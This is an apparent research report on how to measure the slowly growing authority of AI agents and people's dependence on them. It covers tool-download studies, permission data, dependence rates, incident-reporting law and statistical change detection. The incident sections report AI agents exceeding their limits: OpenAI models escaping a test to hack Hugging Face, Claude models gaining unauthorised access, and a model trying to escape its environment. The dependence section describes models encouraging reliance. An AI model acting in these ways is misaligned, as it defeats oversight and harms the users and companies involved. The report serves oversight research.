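In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied what agents can do outside any one developer's products by collecting 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol. Each tool belongs to a "server", a small program that connects agents to a service such as a calendar or a bank. The study covers 19,388 servers and the period from November 2024 to February 2026.

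A language model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read information, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked samples and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein then weighted the tools by their servers' download counts, which were available for 3,854 servers.

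Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. The access these tools give is especially hard to assess because what an agent can reach through a browser depends on which accounts are logged in, so the same tool might let one agent read the news and another pay a supplier.

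Downloads are a poor measure of use. If a company starts 1,000 temporary computers and each downloads a file-editing tool, that adds 1,000 downloads even if the company's agents never edit a file. Another company might download a payment tool once and let its agent pay out $180,000 a month for a year. Agents can also use tools on somebody else's server, or a company's stored copies, without adding any downloads. Stein therefore treats the figures as a guide to trends and cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

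The method also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools for reading invoices and one for paying them, each download adds one use of an action tool, even if the user only wants to read invoices. Stein recorded each server's tools on only one date, so the trend does not show when existing servers added new tools. Given these limits, the rise to 65% is good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can act, but weak evidence of how much access any company has granted.

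The August figures on Claude Code come closer to counting the permissions users grant. A user can write a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed any command, and many others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

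Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, and they apply again if the user leaves auto mode. The agent may therefore use less of its access even though none of it has been revoked.

Agents also ask for more access as an ordinary part of their work. In the February study, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it was to request missing credentials or access. A company that logs who proposed each grant should expect many harmless requests like these.

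### Money: payment tools and automated trading

As part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein also counted servers with payment tools, which increased nearly 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to roughly 177,000. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payments did not take up a larger share of the total. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrencies, where payments are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight.

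The number of payment servers does not show how much money agents control. One server might serve a single hobbyist with $20 in an account, while another serves 5,000 companies. The count also leaves out agents that pay through ordinary shopping websites, because they need only a browser tool.

Anthropic has found some signs of financial activity in its usage data. In the February study, one group of API requests came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic's model rated this group 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the company's March data also included automated trading and market operations, including monitoring positions and proposing investments. An agent that proposes an investment has no money in the sense used here unless it can also place the order. But if traders nearly always accept its proposals, it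 has their trust, and the practical effect may be similar.

For now, most agents seem to do less consequential work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the tool calls in the February study, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But a payment agent may need only one call to send a large sum, while a coding agent may make hundreds to fix one program. Payment agents' share of calls could greatly understate their share of the money at stake.

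### Dependence: what 1.5 million conversations can show

*Who's in Charge?* analyses about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on several scales, including how much the user relied on Claude. Its ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time. Anthropic published these approximate rates for reliance and dependency:

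| Level | What the conversation suggests | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user checks with Claude out of habit or feels uncomfortable without it | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without it | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user cannot function without it | 1 in 2,500 |

The severe cases include people who consulted Claude before almost everything they did, and even asked whether to shower or eat first. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 40,000 severe cases daily.

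The rates count conversations rather than people. If severely dependent users have ten times as many conversations as everyone else, they make up only about one user in 25,000. The model can detect dependence only when it shows in the conversation, and most people have no reason to mention it. A bookkeeper who could no longer close the accounts without Claude might simply ask for help with the accounts, and the first step might filter out that conversation as purely technical. The study is informative about personal dependence but provides little evidence on whether a company could go back to doing its work without AI.

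The study mainly examined whether conversations could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. The rate was one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, where users handed Claude many of their decisions. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

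The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Signs of dependence, attachment and vulnerability also became more common overall.

The researchers could not determine why the rates rose. Part of the increase came from more conversations about personal subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, although it took several months. Users may also have become more comfortable discussing their problems.

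Better models could produce this upward trend even if dependence didn't change. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation, 500 of them to complain about errors, and 40 of the other conversations show signs of dependence. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 40 conversations are now among 750, and their share rises from 4% to 5.3%. The trend is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't yet show that dependence is growing.

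Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more positive ratings than average. This matters for Oberman's example, in which an AI system makes people more reliant because reliant people rate it more highly. The researchers also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and selected the highest-scoring ones. This did not much change how common answers that could weaken people's judgement were. Ordinary ratings might therefore reward a model for encouraging reliance, but the scoring model did not do so strongly.

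### How deeply companies use AI

In an Anthropic survey of more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025, 57% reported using agents for work that went beyond chat and single-step automation. Anthropic published the result in *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, which is partly marketing. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how many agents each company uses.

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites figures from the workforce monitoring company ActivTrak that suggest most AI use at work is shallow. Among more than 120,000 workers, 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had built it firmly into their work. In another ActivTrak analysis, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Most of these people could probably manage without AI.

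Time spent in AI tools is a misleading measure of how much a company depends on agents. The bookkeeping agent's manager spent time using it every day when approving each payment, but almost none once the agent could pay bills alone. By this measure, the company would seem to use AI less just as it became more dependent on it.

AI influence can also shrink, because companies sometimes drop AI systems. Young cites an S&P Global finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in one year. But it is easier to cancel a disappointing trial than to remove an agent that has done good work for a year, so the figure is weak evidence about entrenchment.

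Young proposes using companies' existing logs to place groups of workers in five stages, from first noticing an AI tool to embedding it in their work. So far Young has shown only that software can calculate these stages from artificial data, and nobody has tested the thresholds against real outcomes. The stages are meant to help companies adopt AI successfully, but a company could also use them to decide when to start outage tests, since a team that has fully embedded an agent may be the one that would struggle most without it.

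### Following the same grants over time

None of these studies tracks a set of permissions from the day people granted them, so even the figures on Claude Code's standing rules cannot show how often people take permissions back. Suppose 100 people use the agent, and the number with at least one rule rises from 50 to 55 in five weeks. The published share would be the same whether five people added their first rule and nobody deleted one, or 15 added their first and ten others deleted all of theirs. In the first case permissions only accumulate, while in the second people are reviewing the agent's permissions and taking many back.

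Anthropic could choose 10,000 permission rules at random and check each month which still exist, whether their owners have widened them, and when the agent last used them, without reading any conversations. A software vendor could do the same with payment limits. After a year, either company would know how often people withdraw a permission and whether they become less likely to do so as it gets older. That would be much better evidence of entrenchment than another survey of how many companies use agents.

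More automation could make it harder for developers to study gradual AI influence through usage data. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding tasks were continuing to move from its chat product to automated work through the API, where the company cannot reliably link separate requests.

Discarding small clusters also hides rare but important cases, such as a few banks whose agents can move large sums. A study that counts API customers could miss even the 5,000 companies with bookkeeping agents, because they share one software vendor.

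When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, the system keeps the small clusters that it normally removes, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, although some customers' data remains off limits. Staff could use the same method to look for agents whose authority keeps growing. They would first have to decide that such growth is worth investigating even when no account has broken a rule.

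## What incident reports can and cannot add up to

An incident record is a written account of one harmful, nearly harmful or uninstructed event. Under California's law, for example, it gives the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it happened during the developer's internal use of the model.

No such event occurred during the bookkeeping agent's year, because the manager was satisfied and had nothing to report. The clerk who moved to another job may have been glad to go.

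Giving an agent more authority can even make incidents disappear. Suppose an agent pays 20 bills a month of between $500 and $2,000 without asking anyone. If its limit is $500, all 20 payments count as incidents. When the manager raises the limit to $2,000, the count drops to zero, although the agent behaves exactly as before. A falling count could therefore mean that agents are behaving better or that people now allow more.

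### What the rules count as an incident

Four recent sets of rules define an AI incident.

| Rules | What counts | Who reports, and how fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk systems, usually within 15 days | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
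| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a loss of control or a breach of the model's weights, or deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Developers of the largest models, within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Developers of the largest models, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
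| US agency guidance | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight | Voluntary | Published in October 2026 |

In June, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to start in August 2026 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). This probably delays most incident reports too, because the duty in the table covers only high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Bookkeeping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the main duty would not cover the 5,000 companies' agents even once it starts.

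California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Under the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done something specific, such as evading control or committing what would be theft if a person did it. Suppose a bad update made all 5,000 bookkeeping agents send a full month's budget to the wrong place. The $900 million loss would fall short of the threshold even if the state treated it as one incident.

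New York copied California's definition but gave developers less time to report. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business subject to the developer requirements. In both states, then, the developer has the duty to report, but it may not know that a finance manager has changed a payment limit.

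The federal guidance comes closest to covering slow accumulation. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gave NIST's working definition, which required an AI system's use or malfunction to cause harm. By October, NIST and two security agencies had dropped that requirement in the guidance for what they call a "control incident". They also defined a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised financial transactions among the guidance's examples. (The guidance's title uses "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the current administration's term for AI.)

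If the bookkeeping agent paid a $2,500 bill without approval, that might therefore count. But "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An $1,800 payment on a forged invoice probably would not count, because it is within the agent's limit and a fraudster prompted it. The increase the agent proposed in month 12 probably would not count either, because the manager agreed to it.

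These definitions also exclude some highly unusual events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself has asked the state to expand the law's safeguards.

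There is a good case for legislators to lower the reporting thresholds. They would then learn about more break-ins, but they still wouldn't hear about the finance manager.

### How drug regulators add up weak reports

The best argument for incident reports is that many weak ones can add up to good evidence. A patient who develops liver trouble after starting a new drug might have developed it anyway, and the doctor who reports the case usually can't tell. Drug regulators collect such reports from many doctors. They rarely know how many people took each drug or what share of reactions doctors report, so they compare the reports about one drug with the reports about all others. If liver trouble makes up a much larger share of the new drug's reports, the regulator has reason to investigate.

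The same method would work for AI agents. Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about agents, and some describe an agent using a permission that nobody remembered granting.

| | Forgotten permission | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 of the bookkeeping model | 24 | 376 | 400 |
| All other models | 176 | 9,424 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Forgotten permissions account for 2% of all reports. If version 2 were typical, 2% of its 400 reports, or 8, would be about them. In symbols, with a, b, c and d for the four inner cells, read left to right and top to bottom, and N for the total, the expected count is

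E = (a + b)(a + c) / N = 400 × 200 / 10,000 = 8.

The database has 24, three times as many. If reports arrived independently at the expected rate, chance would produce 24 or more less than once in 100,000 tries. Regulators often use a slightly different measure, the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the product with all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 6% / 1.83% ≈ 3.3.

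Under a common rule of thumb in drug safety, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and the difference passes a simple statistical test. This example easily meets those conditions. None of the 24 companies could have found the pattern alone, since each saw one odd event that might have been its own administrator's mistake.

Somebody would have to investigate before concluding from the signal that version 2 has a fault. That version's customers might be larger companies with more permissions to forget, or a news story might have prompted them to look for forgotten ones.

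The method compares products with one another, so it cannot detect a change that affects all of them equally, which is where slow accumulation would be strongest. If forgotten permissions rose to 6% of reports for every model, version 2 would still have 24 out of 400, the others would have 576 out of 9,600, and the ratio of the two rates would be 1.

Pooled reports also work better for strange events, such as a rare liver disease, than for common ones. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but older patients often have heart attacks anyway, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial revealed the extra risk. Pooled reports are similarly less useful for detecting higher payment limits, because nobody finds them surprising.

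### Harms that no single report shows

Rao and colleagues list the failure to capture large-scale impacts as a gap in today's incident records. They cite Paeth and colleagues, who ask what a reporting system can do when a harm is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one case.

Jessica Dai and colleagues want individual reports from the public to become a regular part of evaluating AI systems after release. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) presents their method for using these reports to find groups of people whom a system harms more often than others. A rejected mortgage applicant, for example, usually can't tell whether the lender's system treated them unfairly. But if a group makes up 10% of applicants and 20% of complaints, the system may be treating that group unfairly.

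A simplified version shows how the method works. Suppose 10% of companies have used the bookkeeping agent for more than a year, and an analyst suspects that they supply 20% of the reports of bad payments. The analyst keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each report from a long-time user multiplies the score by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. After n reports, k of them from long-time users, the score is

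M = 2^k × (0.8/0.9)^(n − k).

If long-time users supply only 10% of reports, the chance that M ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, so the analyst can check after every report without raising the risk of a false alarm. If the analyst tests 50 groups, the risk of any false alarm is at most 5%. If 32 of the first 160 reports come from long-time users, M is about 1,200, which is above 1,000 and counts as a finding.

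Dai and colleagues tested their method on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. It found groups that researchers already knew to be at greater risk, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them, which is promising for regulators who want to act early. The method could also help detect one form of accumulation, harms that become more common the longer a company uses an agent, because long-time users would file a growing share of the reports.

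But the method needs an assumption about who reports. If long-time users suffer bad payments twice as often as others but report them half as often, they will supply exactly 10% of the reports, and the analyst will not see the problem. Such underreporting is quite likely, because trust makes people check less. If their checking declined as much as the bookkeeping reviewer's, who went from catching nine errors in ten to one in six, errors would have to become more than five times as common just to keep the number of reports steady.

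The analyst also needs to know what share of companies are long-time users, which no incident report contains. The method can find a harm too small or ambiguous for one person to prove, but it relies on reports from people who feel that something went wrong, so it cannot find a change that everybody involved is happy with.

### What the public collections hold

The best-known public collections of AI incidents depend heavily on journalists. The AI Incident Database takes submissions of news articles and other public accounts, which its editors sort into incidents. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and the OECD's *AI risks and incidents* reports that incidents in the media have increased steeply since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI use and the number of journalists writing about it have both grown enormously since then, so the increase is poor evidence that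 a typical AI system has become more dangerous.

The OECD defines a hazard broadly enough to include a circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to harm, so accumulated influence could qualify in principle. In practice, a news outlet would first have to report on a detail such as a payment limit. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends too much on what makes the news. Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that each database has its own criteria, so researchers can't simply combine them.

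IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a newer collection, kept by the cybersecurity company Manifold Security, that focuses on agents. By 30 October 2026, the collection held 59 publicly reported incidents, dated between July 2025 and September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

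Twelve percent of 59 is about seven incidents, too few to fill in a two-by-two table for a model version. Analysts need the version to learn whether many agents share a fault. Reports could easily include it, because the company running the agent usually knows which model it bought or can ask its vendor.

The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Developers release new models so often that customers may be about to switch to a newer one by the time a typical report appears. For influence that builds over years, this delay matters less than the missing model version.

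### What the 2026 disclosures add up to

Counts of this year's incidents vary widely by source. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of a security company, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, and puts the true number at probably more than 80. About half reached somebody outside the company. California sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested that claim. Asianet Newsable, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

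These figures are compatible because they count different things. The largest includes attempts to get around safeguards in tests designed to provoke them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not complete any other way. Developers can run hundreds of thousands of sessions, so a small percentage produces thousands of incidents. If a developer doubles its testing, the count will double even if the model is no worse. A published count is therefore of little use without the number of runs.

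Even so, the disclosures show why people should compare incidents. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone describe OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in. By 26 May, models under test had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed. The break-in began on 9 July, more than six weeks later. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". One agent getting online might look like a faulty test setup, but several in a few weeks would suggest that the models tend to do this. The new federal category of near-misses could encourage developers to count such cases.

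The incident also led Anthropic to review its records, and it found three more cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from wrongly configured tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to the TechRadar article, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines online while the models were told they were offline. The people in charge had misjudged how much access the agents had. A company can make the same mistake with a forgotten password, and a list of what each agent can reach would help in both situations.

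Anthropic's review also shows that incident counts can rise because people start looking. The three cases had already happened, but they were disclosed only after another company had trouble. Anyone who plotted incidents by disclosure date would see a burst in the second half of 2026 and could easily conclude that the models had changed, when the increase came from more searching.

Bad publicity might instead lower the count. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found. If developers conclude that openness leads to lawsuits, they may disclose less. California's law reduces this risk by exempting incident reports from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, but these may not show outsiders which incidents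 involve the same model.

Nearly all of these agents took access that nobody meant to give them, and most did so in training or testing. Incident reports are fairly well suited to recording influence gained this way, but they contain very little about influence that people give to agents, which is the only kind the bookkeeping agent has.

### Reporting a change instead of a harm

Incident reporting seems to lack a change report, a short record that someone files when an AI system's authority, or a company's dependence on it, changes by a set amount. It would use the same fields as the company's log of grants and would not imply wrongdoing.

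The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* already requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the filed information changes materially. The statement does not cover what agents may do, but the requirement shows that legislators will accept a report triggered by change alone.

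Federal agencies have not gone this far. The TechRadar article criticizes the October guidance for listing several layers to monitor but omitting the identities and grants through which a deployed agent acts. NIST may be moving towards this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop report that stresses detailed records of agents, identities and dependence on outside suppliers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to examine how its logging guidance should change for AI. NIST could include changes in authority in that guidance.

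Companies should decide when to report a change in an agent's budget by comparing the budget with its level at the last report. If they report only when the budget rises by 25% in a month, they will never report an agent whose budget grows by 5% a month, though that budget will be 80% larger after a year. If they report whenever the budget has doubled since the last report, the same growth produces a report in the fifteenth month. They should also report when the budget has halved, because otherwise the reports could only add up to an increase.

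In the bookkeeping example, the most the agent could pay in a month rose from $20,000 to $180,000. The company would file a report as the limit passed $40,000, $80,000 and $160,000. It would file a fourth when no one on staff could take over the work any longer, and a fifth when the developer replaced the model. At 15 minutes each, the five reports would take the company 75 minutes a year. All 5,000 companies together would file 25,000 reports and spend 6,250 hours on them, roughly the working year of three or four people.

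This is probably too optimistic. A company with 300 agents would have far more to file, and someone has to discover that a threshold has been passed before spending 15 minutes on the form. People at NIST's workshops already complained that paperwork discourages monitoring. No agency could read millions of reports individually, but it wouldn't need to, because the totals matter more than any single report.

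If the companies set their payment limits in the software vendor's product, the vendor could count the increases and decreases automatically and send one table a month, sorted by model version. These twelve filings a year would replace most of the 25,000. The vendor can't see whether a clerk has left, so measuring dependence would still require asking each company, perhaps once a year.

Change reports should be treated as information sharing, not as reports of incidents or near-misses. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a NIST workshop presentation, separates formal incident reports from information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions. National Law Review expects the new federal definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that companies must hand over in lawsuits, so a finance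 manager who thought a higher limit would be recorded as a near-miss might not report it or, worse, might raise the limit informally.

A legal duty for every small company seems hard to justify before anybody has tried this. A trial with a few large vendors would cost little and show whether the monthly tables are accurate enough to be worth having.

The tables would also make ordinary incident reports more useful by supplying the missing denominator. Suppose bad payments by the bookkeeping agents rise from 10 in one year to 45 in the next, while the change reports show that the agents' total monthly budget rose from $100 million to $900 million. Bad payments per $100 million of monthly budget fell from 10 to 5, so the agents became more reliable relative to their budget, although the incident count alone would suggest that the model got worse. The change reports also show that the agents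 can now spend nine times as much, which the incident count would not reveal.

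## Telling unwanted accumulation from ordinary growth

Accurate monthly tables from every vendor, correctly combined, would almost certainly show the total influence of AI systems rising, because companies keep buying agents and the agents keep getting better. Everyone involved may want much of this growth. To find the unwanted part, an analyst has to know what ordinary growth looks like and then explain whatever departs from it.

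### Adoption and wider authority

Suppose 10,000 agents may each pay a bill of up to $500 without approval, so at one bill each they can pay out $5 million. If the number of agents grows by 5% a month and the average limit by 3%, then after 24 months they can pay out

$5 million × 1.05^24 × 1.03^24 ≈ $32.8 million.

Adoption multiplied the total by 3.2, since there are now about 32,000 agents. Wider authority multiplied it by 2.0, since the average limit is now about $1,016. The analyst should report these as factors because the dollar increase can't be split cleanly between the two causes. Adoption alone would have added $11.1 million and wider authority alone $5.2 million, but the total rose by $27.8 million. The remaining $11.5 million comes from the new agents also having the higher limit.

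Growth through adoption is easy to explain, since each new customer chose to buy the product, but it can still be a problem. If all the new agents run on one model, more agents come under common control. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation for each model.

An agent can also earn wider authority by making fewer errors. The bookkeeping agent's limit for a single bill quadrupled in a year, while rechecks found that its error rate fell from 5% to 3%. If losses scale with the limit, the manager could have multiplied the limit by about 1.7 without raising the expected loss per bill. The remaining factor of 2.4 needs another explanation. Perhaps the first limit was too cautious, or approving bills cost more than the errors it prevented. Or perhaps the manager trusted the agent more than its work deserved.

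### Adding up small departures

Monthly growth is noisy, which makes a small lasting change hard to see. Suppose the average limit normally grows by 3% a month, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If growth speeds up to 5%, most months will look only slightly high. Under one common rule, an alarm requires a single reading more than three standard deviations from normal. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this rule takes about 44 readings on average, or nearly four years of monthly data, to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation like this one.

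The cumulative-sum test is faster because it adds up small departures. Let z(t) be the number of standard deviations by which growth in month t exceeds the expected rate. The analyst calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k),

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when S goes above a threshold h. As Bourazas explains in *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture notes, subtracting k makes the sum drift downwards when nothing has changed. Resetting negative sums to zero stops a quiet period from hiding a later change. The best k is half the shift that the analyst wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

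The invented readings below begin when growth speeds up. With h = 4, the alarm comes in month 8, although no monthly reading reached 9%, the level three standard deviations above normal.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in average limit | 4% | 6% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| z | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| S | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

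This delay is typical. By a formula that Bourazas gives, a shift of this size takes about eight readings to detect on average, and false alarms come about 338 readings apart on average, or 28 years of monthly data. The settings are also conventional. *To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component* (Tomak, Bek and Tomak, 2015) uses cumulative sums to check the angle of hip implants and describes k = 0.5 with h between 4 and 5 as the general preference.

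After eight months of growth at 5% a month, limits are about 17% higher than they would have been at 3%. That excess seems tolerable in exchange for a reliable alarm. But by the same formula, a slower acceleration produces a larger excess before anyone notices.

| Extra growth per month | Average time to alarm | Excess in limits by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8 months | 17% |
| 1 point | 27 months | 30% |
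| 0.5 points | 77 months | 45% |

Tuning the test for slower changes helps only somewhat. With k = 0.25 and a similar rate of false alarms, the half-point acceleration still takes about 56 months to detect.

These figures hold only if one month's reading does not help predict the next, which is unlikely for payment limits. Companies may review budgets every January, and managers may raise limits for several months in a row after a new model is released. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings can cut the time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The standard remedy is to model the usual pattern, including the January reviews, and run the test on the difference between each reading and its predicted value.

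### When only a few agents change

Now suppose only 1% of the 10,000 agents speed up, again by 2 points a month. Average growth across all agents rises by 0.02 points, a hundredth of its usual variation. The average wait for an alarm falls from 338 months to about 316, so nearly every alarm would be false. Monitoring the average would not reveal the fast agents, even though their limits were doubling every 14 months.

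An analyst can find them by dividing the agents into cohorts, which are groups that share something such as a vendor, a model version or a start date, and comparing each cohort with all the other agents. This removes variation that all agents share, such as the effect of the January reviews. Suppose each agent's monthly growth still has a standard deviation of 10 points, because managers raise limits in occasional jumps. The average of 100 agents has a standard deviation of only 1 point, since independent jumps partly cancel. If the 100 fast agents form one cohort, their extra 2 points are a shift of two standard deviations, which the test would find in about three months.

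Grouping customers by start date also corrects a misleading average. Suppose every company starts its agent at $500 and then raises the limit by 3% a month, while the number of agents grows by 5% a month as before. After 24 months, the original customers have a limit of $1,016, but the average across all customers is only $777 because so many are new. An analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that authority was growing by 1.9% a month, when every company was raising it by 3%.

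Testing more cohorts produces more false alarms. At these settings, the analyst should expect one or two false alarms a month from testing 500 cohorts, and about 30 from testing all 10,000 agents separately. An analyst could probably investigate two a month, but 30 might be too many.

If the analyst does not know which cohort to look at, a tail statistic can help. It measures the most unusual agents instead of the average one. For each agent, the analyst calculates a p-value, the chance that an unchanged agent would look at least this unusual. When nothing has changed, about 100 of 10,000 agents will have a p-value below 1%. If 180 do, something has probably happened to about 80 of them, even if no single agent's record is convincing. A method called higher criticism looks for the cutoff at which this excess is clearest. With N agents and p_(n) as the nth smallest p-value, it calculates

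HC = max over n of √N × (n/N − p_(n)) / √( (n/N)(1 − n/N) ).

In the example, the cutoff at 180 agents gives a value of about 6. The analyst raises an alarm if the maximum exceeds a threshold, which they can set using simulations.

When only a few data streams change, tests designed for that case can detect the change much sooner than a test that pools all streams evenly. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, compared several tests on 10,000 simulated streams, after tuning each test to give about one false alarm in 5,000 readings. When 100 streams changed, the pooled test took about 263 readings to detect it, while most of the tests designed for changes in a few streams took between four and seven. When all 10,000 changed, even the pooled test needed only one reading, so pooling is a poor choice mainly when few streams change.

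Higher criticism also flags every agent up to the best cutoff as a suspect. In the example, about 100 of the 180 flagged agents would be false positives. The simulated streams were also independent, whereas agents that share a model or a vendor are not. Gong and colleagues expect the method to work under mild dependence, but a price rise that pushed up limits across one industry could easily look like a hidden group of fast agents.

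There is also a limit to how quickly any test can detect a change. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) shows how the shortest achievable delay depends on the share of streams that change. When very few change, the delay grows with the total number of streams. A better record of what agents have in common might therefore help more than a better test statistic.

### What to compare growth with

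All these tests need an expected growth rate. A moving baseline takes it from recent months, so it adapts as the market matures and ordinary growth changes, but it also adapts to unwanted growth. If the growth rate rises by 0.1 points a month, each reading is only 0.35 points above the average of the previous six months. That is about 0.18 standard deviations, less than the k of 0.5 that the test subtracts, so S will usually stay near zero. But after two years, the growth rate will be 2.4 points higher than at the start.

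Disease surveillance has a similar difficulty. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* describes a cumulative-sum test with baselines of 4, 6, 8 and 12 weeks. The 4-week baseline rarely produced signals, while the 12-week baseline produced them so often that the researchers suspected it was oversensitive. They chose the 8-week baseline.

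The analyst should probably run two tests, one with a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and one with a fixed baseline, such as the first year's growth, to catch slow ones. The fixed baseline will eventually go out of date. Whoever replaces it should write down why, because updating it whenever it causes an alarm would turn it into a moving baseline.

Privacy protection makes detection slower. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, calculate a cumulative sum for each stream, add the sums together, and add random noise to both the total and the alarm threshold. When privacy is strong, halving ε, the limit on how much the output can reveal, roughly doubles their upper bound on the detection delay. Their guarantee covers only one reading from one stream, so it would hide a company's payment limit for March but give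 weaker protection to the whole year's record.

### Four signs of influence-seeking

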